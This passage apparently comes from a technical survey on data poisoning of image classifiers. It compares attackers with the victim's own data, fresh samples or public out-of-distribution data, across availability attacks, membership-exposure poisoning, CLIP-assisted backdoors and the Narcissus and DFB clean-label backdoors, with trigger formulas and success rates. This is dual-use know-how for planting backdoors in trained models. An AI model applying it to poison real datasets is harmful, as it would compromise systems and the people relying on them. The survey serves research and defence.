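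With full knowledge, the attacker uses the victim's own clean images, so $E'=E$. For the sampling oracle, Yu and Sakuma divide each benchmark into three separate parts, $C$, $E$ and $E'$. The attacker never sees $E$ and doesn't know its size, so Yu and Sakuma make $E'$ the same size as $C$. In both settings the attacker crafts the poison on a small three-layer network. The victim trains a ResNet-18, except on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where it also uses the small network.

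The table shows the victim's accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The figure before the slash is for an attacker with full knowledge, and the figure after it is for an attacker with the sampling oracle. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker.

| Benchmark | No poison | 40% poisoned | 60% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 71.5 / 72.0 | 63.8 / 64.1 | 57.8 / 60.2 |
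| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 77.4 | 59.6 / 61.0 | 41.0 / 43.8 | 33.7 / 36.4 |
| SVHN | 96.1 | 81.5 / 82.7 | 73.4 / 71.0 | 62.5 / 65.7 |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 62.1 | 49.7 / 50.6 | 44.3 / 42.3 | 39.8 / 37.3 |

The attack does slightly worse with the oracle in nine of the twelve comparisons and slightly better in three. The largest difference is 3.2 percentage points and the average is 0.7, while the attack lowers the victim's performance by 11 to 44 points. So knowing the victim's actual clean images helps this attack very little.

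The two runs differ in more than the attacker's knowledge, though. If the three parts add up to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a victim with 80% poison trains on about 28,000 images in the oracle run and on all 50,000 in the full-knowledge run. A smaller training set lowers accuracy even without an attack, which would make the oracle attack look stronger than it is. Another difference would make it look weaker. At 80% poison, $E'$ is four times as large as $E$, so the attacker prepares for much more clean data than the victim has. On CIFAR-10, the oracle's disadvantage is at most half a point at 40% and 60% poison, but 2.4 points at 80% and 4.6 at 100%, where the victim has no clean images. Some of that loss probably comes from misjudging the amount of clean data rather than from having the wrong samples, although the other benchmarks show no such regular pattern.

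The attack also needs a lot of poison and large perturbations. The figures above allow changes of 25 out of 255 per pixel value, compared with the more common limit of 16. With a limit of 16 and 40% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, accuracy falls only to 91.1%. With a limit of 25 and 20% poisoned, it falls only to 88.4%. A victim who keeps track of sources can also find the poison by training a separate model on each source, since a model trained only on the poisoned one performs very badly. Yu and Sakuma used this method and detected the poisoned source every time.

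Yu and Sakuma's experiment tests only one of the four uses of data, the stand-ins for clean examples. The attacker's base samples are the owner's images, which make up at least 40% of the victim's training set in the successful attacks. Yu and Sakuma point out that an owner who can't collect new images could set aside some of the original ones as $E'$. That is reasonable for someone with thousands of images from the right distribution, but it doesn't help an outsider who has none.

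### Older tests with targeted poison

An earlier experiment, in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019), varied the data for the surrogate model. The paper's convex polytope attack was designed to work even when the victim's network differs from the attacker's. Feature collision relies on a close match between poison and target, which is easily lost in another network. The convex polytope attack instead surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned images. Because a linear last layer separates classes with flat boundaries, if it puts all the surrounding poisons in one class, it must put the target there too. The target only has to lie somewhere inside the shape the poisons form, which is easier to achieve in a network the attacker has never seen.

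In the main experiments, the attacker's surrogates and the victim's network were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images. Zhu and colleagues then trained 12 surrogates on 2,400 images per class and tested the poison on victim networks that shared either half or none of their pretraining images with the surrogates. Each victim network's last layer was retrained on 500 images, five of them poisoned. Even without overlap, the poison worked on architectures not among the surrogates, though it worked better against large networks than small ones. The test used fresh data only for pretraining. The attacker still made the poison from five ship images in the victim's retraining set.

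Later tests found the attack fragile outside its original setting. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reproduced it with 88% success in that setting, but success fell to 19% when the victim's network was trained with a more common method and standard image augmentation. In their benchmark, which limits pixel changes to 8 out of 255, the attack succeeded 7% of the time against unfamiliar architectures and less than 1% of the time when the victim trained from scratch. The overlap experiment therefore shows that fresh samples could replace the original ones under conditions that already favored the attacker.

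The FAIL study by Suciu and colleagues has the clearest evidence that fresh samples can be worse. Their targeted attack, StingRay, starts with base samples that resemble the target but have the label the attacker wants. It then adds some of the target's features to them. In the malware experiment, the attacker wants a detector to classify one malicious Android app as harmless. The attacker adds ten of that app's features, such as permissions, to harmless apps that the victim will still label as harmless.

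When Suciu and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's entire training set of 85,148 apps, the attack succeeded in 50% of 1,717 attempts. It succeeded in 27% with 8,514 apps taken from that training set, and in 21% with 8,514 fresh apps from the same distribution. So having a tenth as much data lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points, and having different apps lowered it by only 6 more.

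Those figures assume that the attacker releases the poison only when the attack works on the surrogate. If the attacker releases it every time, the attack succeeds 27% of the time with the victim's apps and 24% with fresh ones, so the gap is smaller still. Attackers with little data also can't judge their chances well. The one with 8,514 fresh apps expected to succeed 53% of the time.

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, StingRay succeeded against 70 of 100 targets with full knowledge and against 69 when part of the training set was unknown. The second attacker still had 80% of the victim's training images, plus 5,000 new ones, so this is limited evidence that an attacker can do without the training data. When Suciu and colleagues gave the attacker more new images, fewer attacks succeeded. They think this attacker was more likely to pick base samples that were missing from the victim's training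 set, so the poison lacked the clean neighbours it relied on. With only 100 targets, however, a difference of a few attacks could be chance.

Suciu and colleagues also report that incomplete training data did much more to weaken an evasion attack, which alters an input to a trained model. The attack's success on handwritten digits fell from 80% to 18–19%. Because this is a different kind of attack, the result does not show how well poison transfers.

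### Tests since 2025

Most recent poisoning papers do not vary whether the attacker has the victim's own samples or fresh ones. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of how to pick images for a backdoor, the "black-box" attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or training procedure, but has the complete clean training set and alters it directly. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), the attacker trains a surrogate to decide which programs would make the best poison. In one of the partial-knowledge settings, the surrogate is trained on a subset of the victim's data rather than on fresh samples. As the malware results show, this mainly tests the effect of having less data.

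The backdoor attack in *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) comes closer to the sampling oracle. The attacker uses a small local dataset from the victim's distribution and a pretrained surrogate model to design a trigger whose features fall in the sparsely populated region between classes. Poisoning five CIFAR-10 training images (0.01% of the set) gave success rates of at least 94% on standard convolutional networks. But the attacker used the victim's own data in the white-box runs, and the black-box runs differ from these in that the surrogate's architecture doesn't match the victim's, so the results don't isolate the effect of using a completely separate set of images.

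*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) justifies assuming full knowledge in a footnote, which says that attacks using surrogate models suffer a severe drop in performance. The footnote cites the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, whose black-box tests gave the attacker the wrong architecture. The drop they measured is therefore not evidence about how having different data affects an attack.

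Earlier proofs showed that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor if the attacker knows either the exact training set or the exact distribution. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one is also enough for an attacker who has seen none of the victim's training examples. The attacker needs to know the maximum size of an input, the number of training examples, the learning algorithm and its regularisation setting. Linear regression and multi-layer networks require some further information. If the clean data don't vary in the direction of the poisoned example, the backdoored model behaves identically to a clean one on ordinary inputs. An attacker who can find such a direction has little need for samples of the clean data.

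### When the exact training set matters

Fresh samples can work because poison acts mostly through features that many examples share. A network that learns to recognise ships from thousands of images would learn much the same features from a different set of ship images. Zhu and colleagues rely on this when they argue that one small perturbation can mislead many models, provided the models learned from the same or similar data.

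Simple statistics show how the size of the training set comes in. Suppose an attack depends on an average over the clean examples, as gradient cancelling depends on their mean gradient. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one component of that gradient from example to example. If the victim has $n$ clean examples and the attacker has $m$ fresh ones, their two averages typically differ by about

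$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m}.$$

If the attacker and the victim each have 20,000 examples, the difference is $0.01\sigma$, which is negligible for most purposes. If the victim has only 20 examples, the difference is at least $0.22\sigma$ however many samples the attacker draws, because the attacker can learn more about the distribution from extra samples but can't learn which 20 examples the victim has.

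The same applies to a rare class in a large dataset. If a classifier learns from a million images but only 20 show a particular bird, the relevant $n$ for an attack on that bird is close to 20. Individual examples can also matter. Suppose one training example in 10,000 is correctly labeled and similar enough to the attacker's target to protect it from the poison. A training set of 10,000 examples then has about a 63% chance of containing at least one. An attacker with a perfect sampling oracle can work out those odds, but only one who sees the training set knows whether to add more poison or choose another target.

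Targeted attacks are especially vulnerable to this kind of bad luck because they succeed or fail on a single input. An availability attack averages its effect over thousands of test images, which may be why the two settings gave such similar results in Yu and Sakuma's experiment. Using only a few poisoned examples adds to the risk, since there are fewer others to compensate if one has no effect. But the one-poison proof shows that an attacker who uses few examples doesn't always need the exact training set. Whether they need it depends on whether the poison has to compete with particular clean examples or can use a direction that the clean examples leave almost empty.

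Finally, some attackers need the actual training examples rather than fresh samples, because they replace chosen examples with poisoned versions, as in *Diversity Matters* and the code study. Someone who distributes a dataset could plausibly do this, but someone who can only add to it could not.

### The dispute over assuming full knowledge

Critics object that assuming the attacker has full knowledge makes attacks look more dangerous than they are. Suciu and colleagues argue that tests that overestimate the attacker misrepresent the threat to real systems, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that many published methods do much worse in realistic conditions. Even researchers who accept this criticism have often limited what the attacker knows about the victim's model or training while leaving the attacker's data unchanged. Lu, Kamath and Yu write in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks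 on Neural Networks* (2022) that the assumed knowledge "can be too strong", and test an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model or training process. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang vary the victim's regularisation, optimiser and loss function, and their attacks mostly still work.

The usual reply is that a defence should hold against the strongest plausible attacker. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) make both arguments in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. They criticise earlier studies for unrealistic threat models, mainly because those attackers don't try to avoid detection. But their own attacker, who doesn't know which defence the victim uses, does know the training data, the features and the model, which they call "a worst case scenario". Against their stealthiest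 attacks, most of the defences they tested made the model's error larger than it was with no defence.

A defence that relies on secret data can fail badly if an attacker obtains that data. Suciu and colleagues tested RONI, a defence that discards training examples that noticeably reduce accuracy and assumes the attacker can't see the training set. In 97 successful malware attacks by an attacker with full knowledge, it detected none of the poisoned apps.

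Training data are often not secret. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains listed in it. LAION-400M is a public index of web addresses, so the attacker could also download most of the other images. Even a private dataset may leak through the model, and some poisoning attacks aim to make it easier to tell which examples a model trained on.

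Assuming full knowledge is therefore well justified for testing a defence, but much less so for estimating how often real attackers would succeed, because a high success rate with the victim's data could depend on details of that training set. The measurements so far suggest that this dependence is small for large datasets. When the victim mixed the poison with clean images, Yu and Sakuma's attacker lost about three points at most from not knowing those images. StingRay's malware attacker lost far more from having too few apps than from having the wrong ones. A victim with a large dataset gains little by keeping it secret if outsiders can collect a similar one of comparable size.

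## Experiments with samples from a different distribution

An attacker who cannot get data from the victim's source may still find pictures of the same things elsewhere. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain photographs of cats, but CIFAR-10's are only 32 pixels wide, and the two collections differ in framing and sharpness. If the victim trains on CIFAR-10, ImageNet is therefore public out-of-distribution data. Yu and Sakuma's availability attack lost little when fresh images from the same source replaced the victim's own, but a change of source is a harder test. Two research groups have tried it with CIFAR-10 as the victim's dataset. A privacy attack almost stopped working, while backdoor attacks still worked but succeeded less often.

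### Poisoning that exposes the training set

In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) use poison for a purpose outside the usual three aims. Their attacker wants to perform membership inference, which means finding out whether a model was trained on a particular example. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record is in the training set learns that the person has the disease.

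Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. Chen and colleagues score an example with true label $y$ by

$$M=-(1-f_y)\log f_y-\sum_{i\neq y}f_i\log(1-f_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the model's confidence in class $i$. The score is 0 when the model puts all its confidence in the correct label, and it grows as confidence moves to other labels, so a low score suggests a training example. The measure of success is the AUC, which is the probability that a random training example looks more like a member than a random outside example does. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

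The poison widens this gap in confidence for one chosen class. In the dirty-label version, the attacker takes pictures of airplanes, gives each a random wrong label such as "frog" or "truck", and adds them to the training set. The clean and mislabelled airplanes share the same general features, so those features no longer determine the label. The model has to learn details of individual pictures to fit both, and it becomes much more confident about the airplanes it has memorised than about new ones.

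The attack also has a clean-label version, which borrows the feature collision method. The attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled picture of a frog so that the final layers of the victim's network treat it like an airplane labelled as a frog.

In the main experiments, the attacker has fresh samples from the victim's distribution. Chen and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into three separate parts of 10,000 images for the victim's clean training set, a set of non-members, and the attacker's data. The victim keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains two new layers on its output. With 1,000 dirty-label images, the AUC for a ResNet50 rose from 0.597 to 0.930, averaged over the ten classes, while accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 83.2%. With a more elaborate inference method, which trains 128 extra models for comparison, the AUC rose less, from 0.583 to 0.694.

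Chen and colleagues then replaced the attacker's data with 1,000 images of the chosen class from STL-10, a benchmark of larger images taken from ImageNet. They tested only airplanes and cats, and ran only the dirty-label attack, using it to estimate the best the clean-label version could do. The table shows the change in AUC for each pretrained network.

| Network | CIFAR-10 poison, average of ten classes | STL-10 poison, airplanes | STL-10 poison, cats |
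|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | +0.251 | +0.058 | +0.065 |
| InceptionV3 | +0.202 | +0.066 | +0.045 |
| VGG16 | +0.280 | +0.057 | −0.009 |
| ResNet50 | +0.333 | +0.019 | −0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.314 | +0.019 | 0.000 |

The spread between classes is too small to explain this gap, even though the comparison is between an average over ten classes and two particular classes that might be hard ones. For ResNet50, the standard deviation across classes was 0.035 without poison and 0.015 with it, and no value in a set of ten can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. So CIFAR-10 poison must have raised the AUC by at least 0.18 for every class, including airplanes and cats. The paper also gives a direct comparison for airplanes on InceptionV3, where CIFAR-10 poison raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.926, a gain of 0.234, compared with 0.066 for STL-10 poison.

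A few poisoned images from the training distribution can help the attacker more than many from a different distribution. With only 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the average AUC for ResNet50 rose by 0.11, several times the gain for airplanes from 1,000 STL-10 images.

### Why the STL-10 images failed

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the distances between examples, measured in the pretrained network's representation. For each training example $x$ they compute

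$$h(x)=\frac{d_{\text{out}}(x)-d_{\text{in}}(x)}{\min\big(d_{\text{out}}(x),\,d_{\text{in}}(x)\big)},$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the distance to the nearest example with the same label and $d_{\text{out}}$ the distance to the nearest with a different one. Suppose an airplane's nearest fellow airplane is at distance 1 and the nearest picture of anything else at distance 2. Then $h=1$. If the attacker puts a mislabelled airplane at distance 0.5, $h$ falls to $-1$, and the model has to treat the clean airplane as an exception among its neighbours. A low $h$ therefore goes with a high risk of exposure.

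When the poison came from STL-10, the distribution of $h$ on InceptionV3 hardly changed for either class. The mislabelled STL-10 airplanes were rarely close enough to a CIFAR-10 airplane to become its nearest neighbour with a different label. The model could fit their wrong labels without learning anything about the individual CIFAR-10 airplanes nearby.

Image quality may explain the distance. Chen and colleagues resized every image to 96 by 96 pixels, which is STL-10's native size but three times the width of a CIFAR-10 image. The enlarged CIFAR-10 images are blurrier than the STL-10 images, so a network can easily tell them apart. If this is the main cause, an attacker who shrank the STL-10 images to 32 by 32 pixels before inserting them might do much better. The experiment covers only one pair of datasets, processed in one way, and cannot separate the effect of image quality from that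 of differences in what the images show.

### Backdoors made from another source's images

Backdoor attackers do not need to get close to particular training examples, since they bring their own trigger. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*, study victims who combine data from several sources, only one of which the attacker controls. They distinguish three limits on the attacker's data:

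- In a number-constrained attack, the attacker has samples from the victim's distribution, but fewer of them than the victim.
- In a class-constrained attack, the attacker has only some of the classes. At the extreme, all the attacker's images show a single class, which may be the class the trigger should produce (clean-label) or a different one (dirty-label).
- In a domain-constrained attack, the attacker's images come from a different kind of source. At the extreme, none of them comes from the distribution on which the victim will use the model.

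For the domain test, the victim trains a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, and the attacker makes some or all of the poison from ImageNet pictures. Sun and colleagues tried three triggers, each on images labelled as the target class. The first is the BadNets patch, which is 2 by 2 pixels here. The second, Blended, mixes a fixed picture $t$ into each image $x$, turning it into $0.15\,t+0.85\,x$. The third is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that pushes a trained model towards the target class on almost any image. The attacker needs a surrogate model to compute this pattern, and in this test Sun and colleagues let the attacker use one trained on the victim's entire training set.

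The attack's success rate fell as ImageNet images replaced CIFAR-10 images in the poison. The paper plots the success rates without listing the values, so it is clearer that changing the source weakens the attack than by how much.

One comparison suggests that coming from the training distribution is not the most important property of the base samples. With 1,000 poisoned images, 2% of the training set, poison made entirely from ImageNet consistently did better than dirty-label poison made from a single class of CIFAR-10, the victim's own distribution. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of the ImageNet images. That explanation fits the result, but the comparison changes source and diversity together.

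### How the model ties the trigger to other features

Sun and colleagues attribute these losses to what they call entanglement. The attacker wants the model to respond to the trigger alone, but the model learns from whole images. If the poisoned images share other features, the model may come to rely on those features together with the trigger. When the attacker adds the trigger to an ordinary test image, the other features are missing and the trigger may be too weak on its own.

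A small linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model predicts the target class when the weights of the features in an image add up to at least 1. Every poisoned training image contains both the trigger and the sharp texture of an ImageNet photograph, and no clean training image contains either. Weights of 1.2 for the trigger and 0 for the texture fit the training set perfectly, and so do weights of 0.6 for each. If both features are equally strong, gradient descent from zero raises the two weights together and ends with the equal split. A blurry CIFAR-10 test image with the trigger then scores only 0.6, so the attack fails. If half the poison came from CIFAR-10, the trigger would often appear without the texture, and the model would have to give the trigger more weight. This matches Sun and colleagues' finding that the attack was more successful when the poison contained more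 CIFAR-10 images.

Their evidence comes mostly from the class-constrained case. They argue that this constraint should weaken Blended more than BadNets, because Blended's trigger is itself a natural image and is harder to separate from the image underneath. Results on UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs in 21 classes, support this. When the attacker went from images of all classes to images of one, BadNets' success rate fell from 91.6% to 69.2%, while Blended's fell from 79.8% to 32.9%. In their CIFAR-10 tests, clean-label poison from a single class did worst. The victim's clean images already link that class's natural features to the target label, so training does little to make the model learn the trigger.

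Heat maps of the image regions behind the model's decisions also differed a lot between poisoned images with the same trigger. This suggests that the model didn't rely only on the trigger, but it doesn't show that entanglement caused the drop in the attack's success.

*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result in a different setting, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one. In the poisoned data, the trigger patch appeared only on images altered to resemble an Egyptian cat. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when test images had both the alteration and the patch, but at most about 19% of the time when they had only the patch.

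### A public model in place of the surrogate

To reduce entanglement, the attacker can strengthen the trigger or weaken the picture's other features. Either approach requires a model that shows which features matter. Earlier attacks used a model trained on the victim's data. Sun and colleagues instead use CLIP, a public model from OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP turns pictures and text into vectors in the same space, and can classify a picture by finding the caption, such as "a photo of a cat", whose vector is closest. The attacker therefore needs only the names of the victim's classes to get a working classifier.

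They use CLIP in three ways. One is to compute the universal perturbation on CLIP instead of a surrogate. Given the attacker's images $\mathcal{D}'$ and the target class $k$, the trigger is

$$\delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}'}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{CLIP}}(x+\delta),\,k\big).$$

Another trigger, the contrastive trigger, needs no target class. The attacker looks for a pattern that makes different pictures similar to each other in CLIP's representation but makes each picture unlike its own clean version, so that the trigger should stand out from whatever picture it is added to. The remaining technique, clean feature erasing, changes the base samples. Before adding the trigger, the attacker slightly alters each picture to weaken the features by which CLIP would recognise its content. Erasing can be combined with any trigger, including BadNets. Each of these changes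 is usually limited to 8 out of 255 per pixel value.

On CIFAR-100 with a VGG-16 victim and a number-constrained attacker, BadNets succeeded 87.8% of the time and Blended 82.5%, compared with 98.4% for the universal perturbation from CLIP and 98.8% for the contrastive trigger. For clean-label poison from a single class, erasing more than doubled the success rates of all four triggers, but those rates were low to begin with. In the domain-constrained tests, the CLIP triggers generally did better than the older ones. Erasing usually improved results further, though it made the CLIP triggers slightly worse with a MobileNet-V2 victim.

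These gains are relative to triggers that use no model. Sun and colleagues excluded the perturbation computed on the victim's data from their main experiments because the attacker they assumed could not compute it. The results therefore show that CLIP helps an attacker with limited data, but not how much of full access's advantage it restores.

The aerial photographs show more clearly how much a poorly matched surrogate weakens the attack. CLIP learned mostly from ordinary web pictures, so Sun and colleagues also tried a version that other developers had trained further on satellite images. The table gives success rates in per cent for poison from a single class with the wrong label, all with erasing. The number after each model is the limit on pixel changes, out of 255.

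| Trigger | Ordinary CLIP, 8 | Ordinary CLIP, 16 | Satellite CLIP, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 66.1 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| Blended | 33.8 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Universal perturbation | 71.9 | 82.4 | 86.5 |
| Contrastive trigger | 71.7 | 80.5 | 83.3 |

With the smaller limit, erasing with ordinary CLIP barely helped the older triggers. Without erasing, BadNets succeeded 69.2% of the time and Blended 32.9%. The satellite model raised success by 12 to 19 percentage points over ordinary CLIP, depending on the trigger. Doubling the permitted change with ordinary CLIP made up about three-quarters of that difference but made the poison more visible. The attacker's base samples in this test still came from the victim's distribution, so the figures measure only the effect of the mismatch in the surrogate. The training set had only 1,050 images, about 50 of them poisoned.

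### Why a change of source hurts some attacks more

STL-10's images came from ImageNet, so both groups tested roughly the same change of source. The membership attack lost most of its effect, while the backdoors lost only part of theirs. This is probably because the membership attack has to conflict with the victim's own examples, whereas a backdoor teaches the model something new.

Suppose a mislabelled airplane from the training distribution typically lies at distance $r$ from some clean airplane in the victim's representation. If the change of source moves every poisoned image by a distance $s$, at right angles to the ordinary differences between airplanes, the distance becomes $\sqrt{r^2+s^2}$. With $s=3r$, the poison is more than three times as far away, and the clean airplane has closer neighbours that carry the correct label. Adding more poisoned images does not reduce $s$. A trigger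 attack does not require poison near a particular example, because the attacker adds the same pattern to the poison and to the test image, and that part of the signal is the same even when the underlying pictures are very different. The change of source then matters only to the extent that the model also relies on the features that distinguish the two sources.

This explanation is an inference from two studies that differ in much more than the type of attack. Chen and colleagues used fixed pretrained networks and added poison equal to 10% of the clean data, while Sun and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data and trained the victim's whole network. Their results, an AUC and a success rate, are also not on the same scale. A proper test would make both kinds of poison from the same foreign images and insert them into the same victim's data.

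If the explanation is right, targeted feature-collision attacks should also become less effective when their base samples come from a different distribution, but the drop should be smaller than for the membership attack, because the attacker has the target image and can adjust each poisoned picture towards it. The victim's other examples would matter mainly because they counteract the poisoned ones. The drop for clean-label backdoors would be between those two, because the victim's clean pictures of the target class also counteract the poisoned ones.

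The relevant distance is the one in the victim's representation, which an attacker may not be able to measure. The same STL-10 poison pictures produced different gains on different networks, from 0.065 to −0.017 for cats. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) measures such distances and finds them substantially larger between two collections of aerial photographs than between two halves of one collection. However, its attacker tampers with a pretrained network instead of the victim's training data.

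Even a good measure of similarity might not predict whether an attack succeeds. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied how many training examples and classes the attacker's surrogate shared with the victim's model, from none to all, while keeping both training sets the same size. Attack success did not rise with overlap as expected, and the pattern differed between datasets. These were evasion attacks, so the result only suggests that the same might be true of poisoning.

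The choice of attack method can matter more than how much the attacker's data differ from the training data. *The Gradient Puppeteer* (2025) studies attacks on federated learning, in which participants keep their data private and send only training gradients to a server. The attacker alters the shared model so that these gradients reveal the participants' pictures. When participants had CIFAR-10 data, the attack recovered pictures of similar quality whether the attacker's own data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. According to the paper, SEER, a rival method with the same aim, requires data that match the participants'.

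## Backdoor attacks built from public data

If the choice of method can matter more than how well two datasets match, backdoors are good candidates for an attacker without matching data, because they can work with little data. Since 2022, researchers have designed backdoor attacks for attackers who have images of only one class, and one group claims its attack needs no training data.

### Any picture with a false label

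BadNets, which puts a fixed patch and a false label on ordinary pictures, needs almost nothing from the training distribution. *DFB* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used it as a baseline for its own attack. With 50 such images in the CIFAR-10 training set (0.1% of it), the victim's model assigned 93.7% of patched test images to the chosen class. The rate was 41.3% with 20 images on TSRD, a set of traffic signs in 58 classes, but only 1.4% with 25 images on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

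The attack on Tiny-ImageNet probably failed because the task is too hard for a network to learn a small patch from a few dozen examples. The smaller number of images is not the main reason, since *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports a success rate of 0.4% with 50 images there and 88.1% with 25 images on CIFAR-10. A lack of matching data does not seem to be the cause either, because Zeng and colleagues describe the standard attack as using clean pictures from the victim's other classes. They note that most earlier studies poisoned 5–20% of the training set.

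Ma and colleagues do not state where the pictures for their baseline came from, so the 93.7% figure is not evidence that pictures from any source would work equally well. In the domain-constrained tests described earlier, poison made from another source's pictures worked, but less often. The false label is still the bigger problem for the attacker, because a person can spot it and many attackers cannot assign it.

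### Why correct labels make the attack harder

A clean-label backdoor puts the trigger only on pictures that show the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Madry explain in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) that the model is likely to ignore the trigger if the natural features are enough to classify the picture.

In a standard classifier, each training example changes the weight between a feature and the example's label in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current confidence in that label. If the model is 99% confident that a picture of a frog is a frog, $1-p$ is 0.01, and a trigger on that picture gains very little weight. If a picture of a truck is labelled "frog", $p$ might be 0.001, so the trigger gains weight about a hundred times as fast.

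In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zeng and colleagues, the BadNets success rate fell from 88.1% to 2.6% when the 25 images had correct labels. With correct labels, BadNets and two other attacks had to poison 70% of the target class to exceed 90% success. That much poisoning lowered the model's accuracy on clean images of that class from 94% to about 85%, which a victim could notice.

Attackers can avoid this by making the natural features harder to recognise, which usually takes more data. Turner and colleagues alter the pictures with adversarial perturbations, or use a GAN to mix in features of other classes. Zeng and colleagues point out that both techniques, and attacks like Sleeper Agent that train a surrogate on the full task, need samples from every class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also associates clean-label attacks with more elaborate optimisation,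 greater access to the model, or surrogate data.

The alternative is to poison more images. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add a fixed signal to pictures of the target class. The version that later studies use, called SIG, is a faint wave pattern. It requires no surrogate model and no data from other classes. In tests that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Checkerboard*, SIG succeeded 0.4% of the time with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 92.5% of the time with 500, although the 500-image test used SIG's published settings.

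### Narcissus

Zeng and colleagues wanted a clean-label attack that works with little poison and without the other classes. Their example is a person who contributes photographs of their own face to a recognition system and has no access to anyone else's. They also introduced the term "public out-of-distribution" data. The attack, Narcissus, has four steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on a public dataset. For CIFAR-10 this is Tiny-ImageNet, for a set of celebrity faces called PubFig it is another face collection, and for Tiny-ImageNet it is a general object collection, Caltech-256. The attacker then trains the surrogate for five more rounds on images of the target class.
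2. The attacker computes the trigger, a faint pattern that covers the whole picture.
3. The attacker adds the trigger to a few randomly chosen images of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
4. After deployment, the attacker adds the trigger to a test image at three times its original strength.

The trigger in step 2 is the solution of

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{x\in D_t}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta;\theta_{\text{sur}}),\,t\big),$$

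where $D_t$ contains the images of the target class $t$, $\theta_{\text{sur}}$ are the surrogate's parameters, and $\epsilon$ is 16 out of 255. Every picture in the sum already belongs to the target class, so the pattern makes birds look even more like birds to the surrogate. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a direction that points towards the inside of the class. They argue that it depends mainly on how the target-class images cluster and much less on the boundaries with other classes, which the attacker does not know.

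On Tiny-ImageNet, Narcissus succeeded 85.81% of the time with 50 poisoned images (0.05% of the training set). The best earlier clean-label attack that works on test images of any class reached 1.72%, although it had the full training set. Two others, which Zeng and colleagues tested only on images of one source class, reached 2.5% and 4.0%. Narcissus also succeeded 97.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, and 99.9% of the time on PubFig with three. The earlier attacks were designed for far more poisoned images, so the comparison doesn't show how they perform at their best.

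Narcissus still uses real target-class images to tune the surrogate, to compute the trigger and as base samples. In the experiments these images come from the victim's dataset. Zeng and colleagues removed only the tuning. Without it, success on CIFAR-10 was between 70.6% and 85.9%, depending on how long they optimised the trigger, compared with 97.4% for the full attack. The surrogate can therefore be trained entirely on public data with a moderate drop in success. But the trigger was still optimised on bird images from the victim's dataset and inserted into such images, so this ablation does not show what an attacker without them could achieve.

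The public data may also be closer to the victim's than they seem. Zeng and colleagues state that Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share no classes, but the standard Tiny-ImageNet contains geese and king penguins, and their target class in CIFAR-10 was "bird". Unless they removed those pictures, the datasets partly overlap in content even though their class names differ.

Other researchers have had less success with Narcissus. Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues (*Wicked Oddities*, 2024) also poisoned 25 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and measured an attack success rate of 56.2%. Yang and colleagues measured 0.5% with 20 images and a pixel limit of 10, and 1.0% when they made the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time. With 500 poisoned images and the published settings, they got only 50.1%.

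Weaker triggers explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Zeng and colleagues reported about 31% success with 25 images and a pixel limit of only 2. Even at triple strength, that trigger would be weaker than the one that failed for Yang and colleagues. The target class also differed, with Yang and colleagues targeting airplanes instead of birds. The original figures are therefore better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it would succeed.

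### DFB and the claim of needing no data

Ma and colleagues propose DFB, an attack meant to work for someone who knows only the name of one class. Its trigger hides the features of the target class, which is the opposite of what the Narcissus trigger does.

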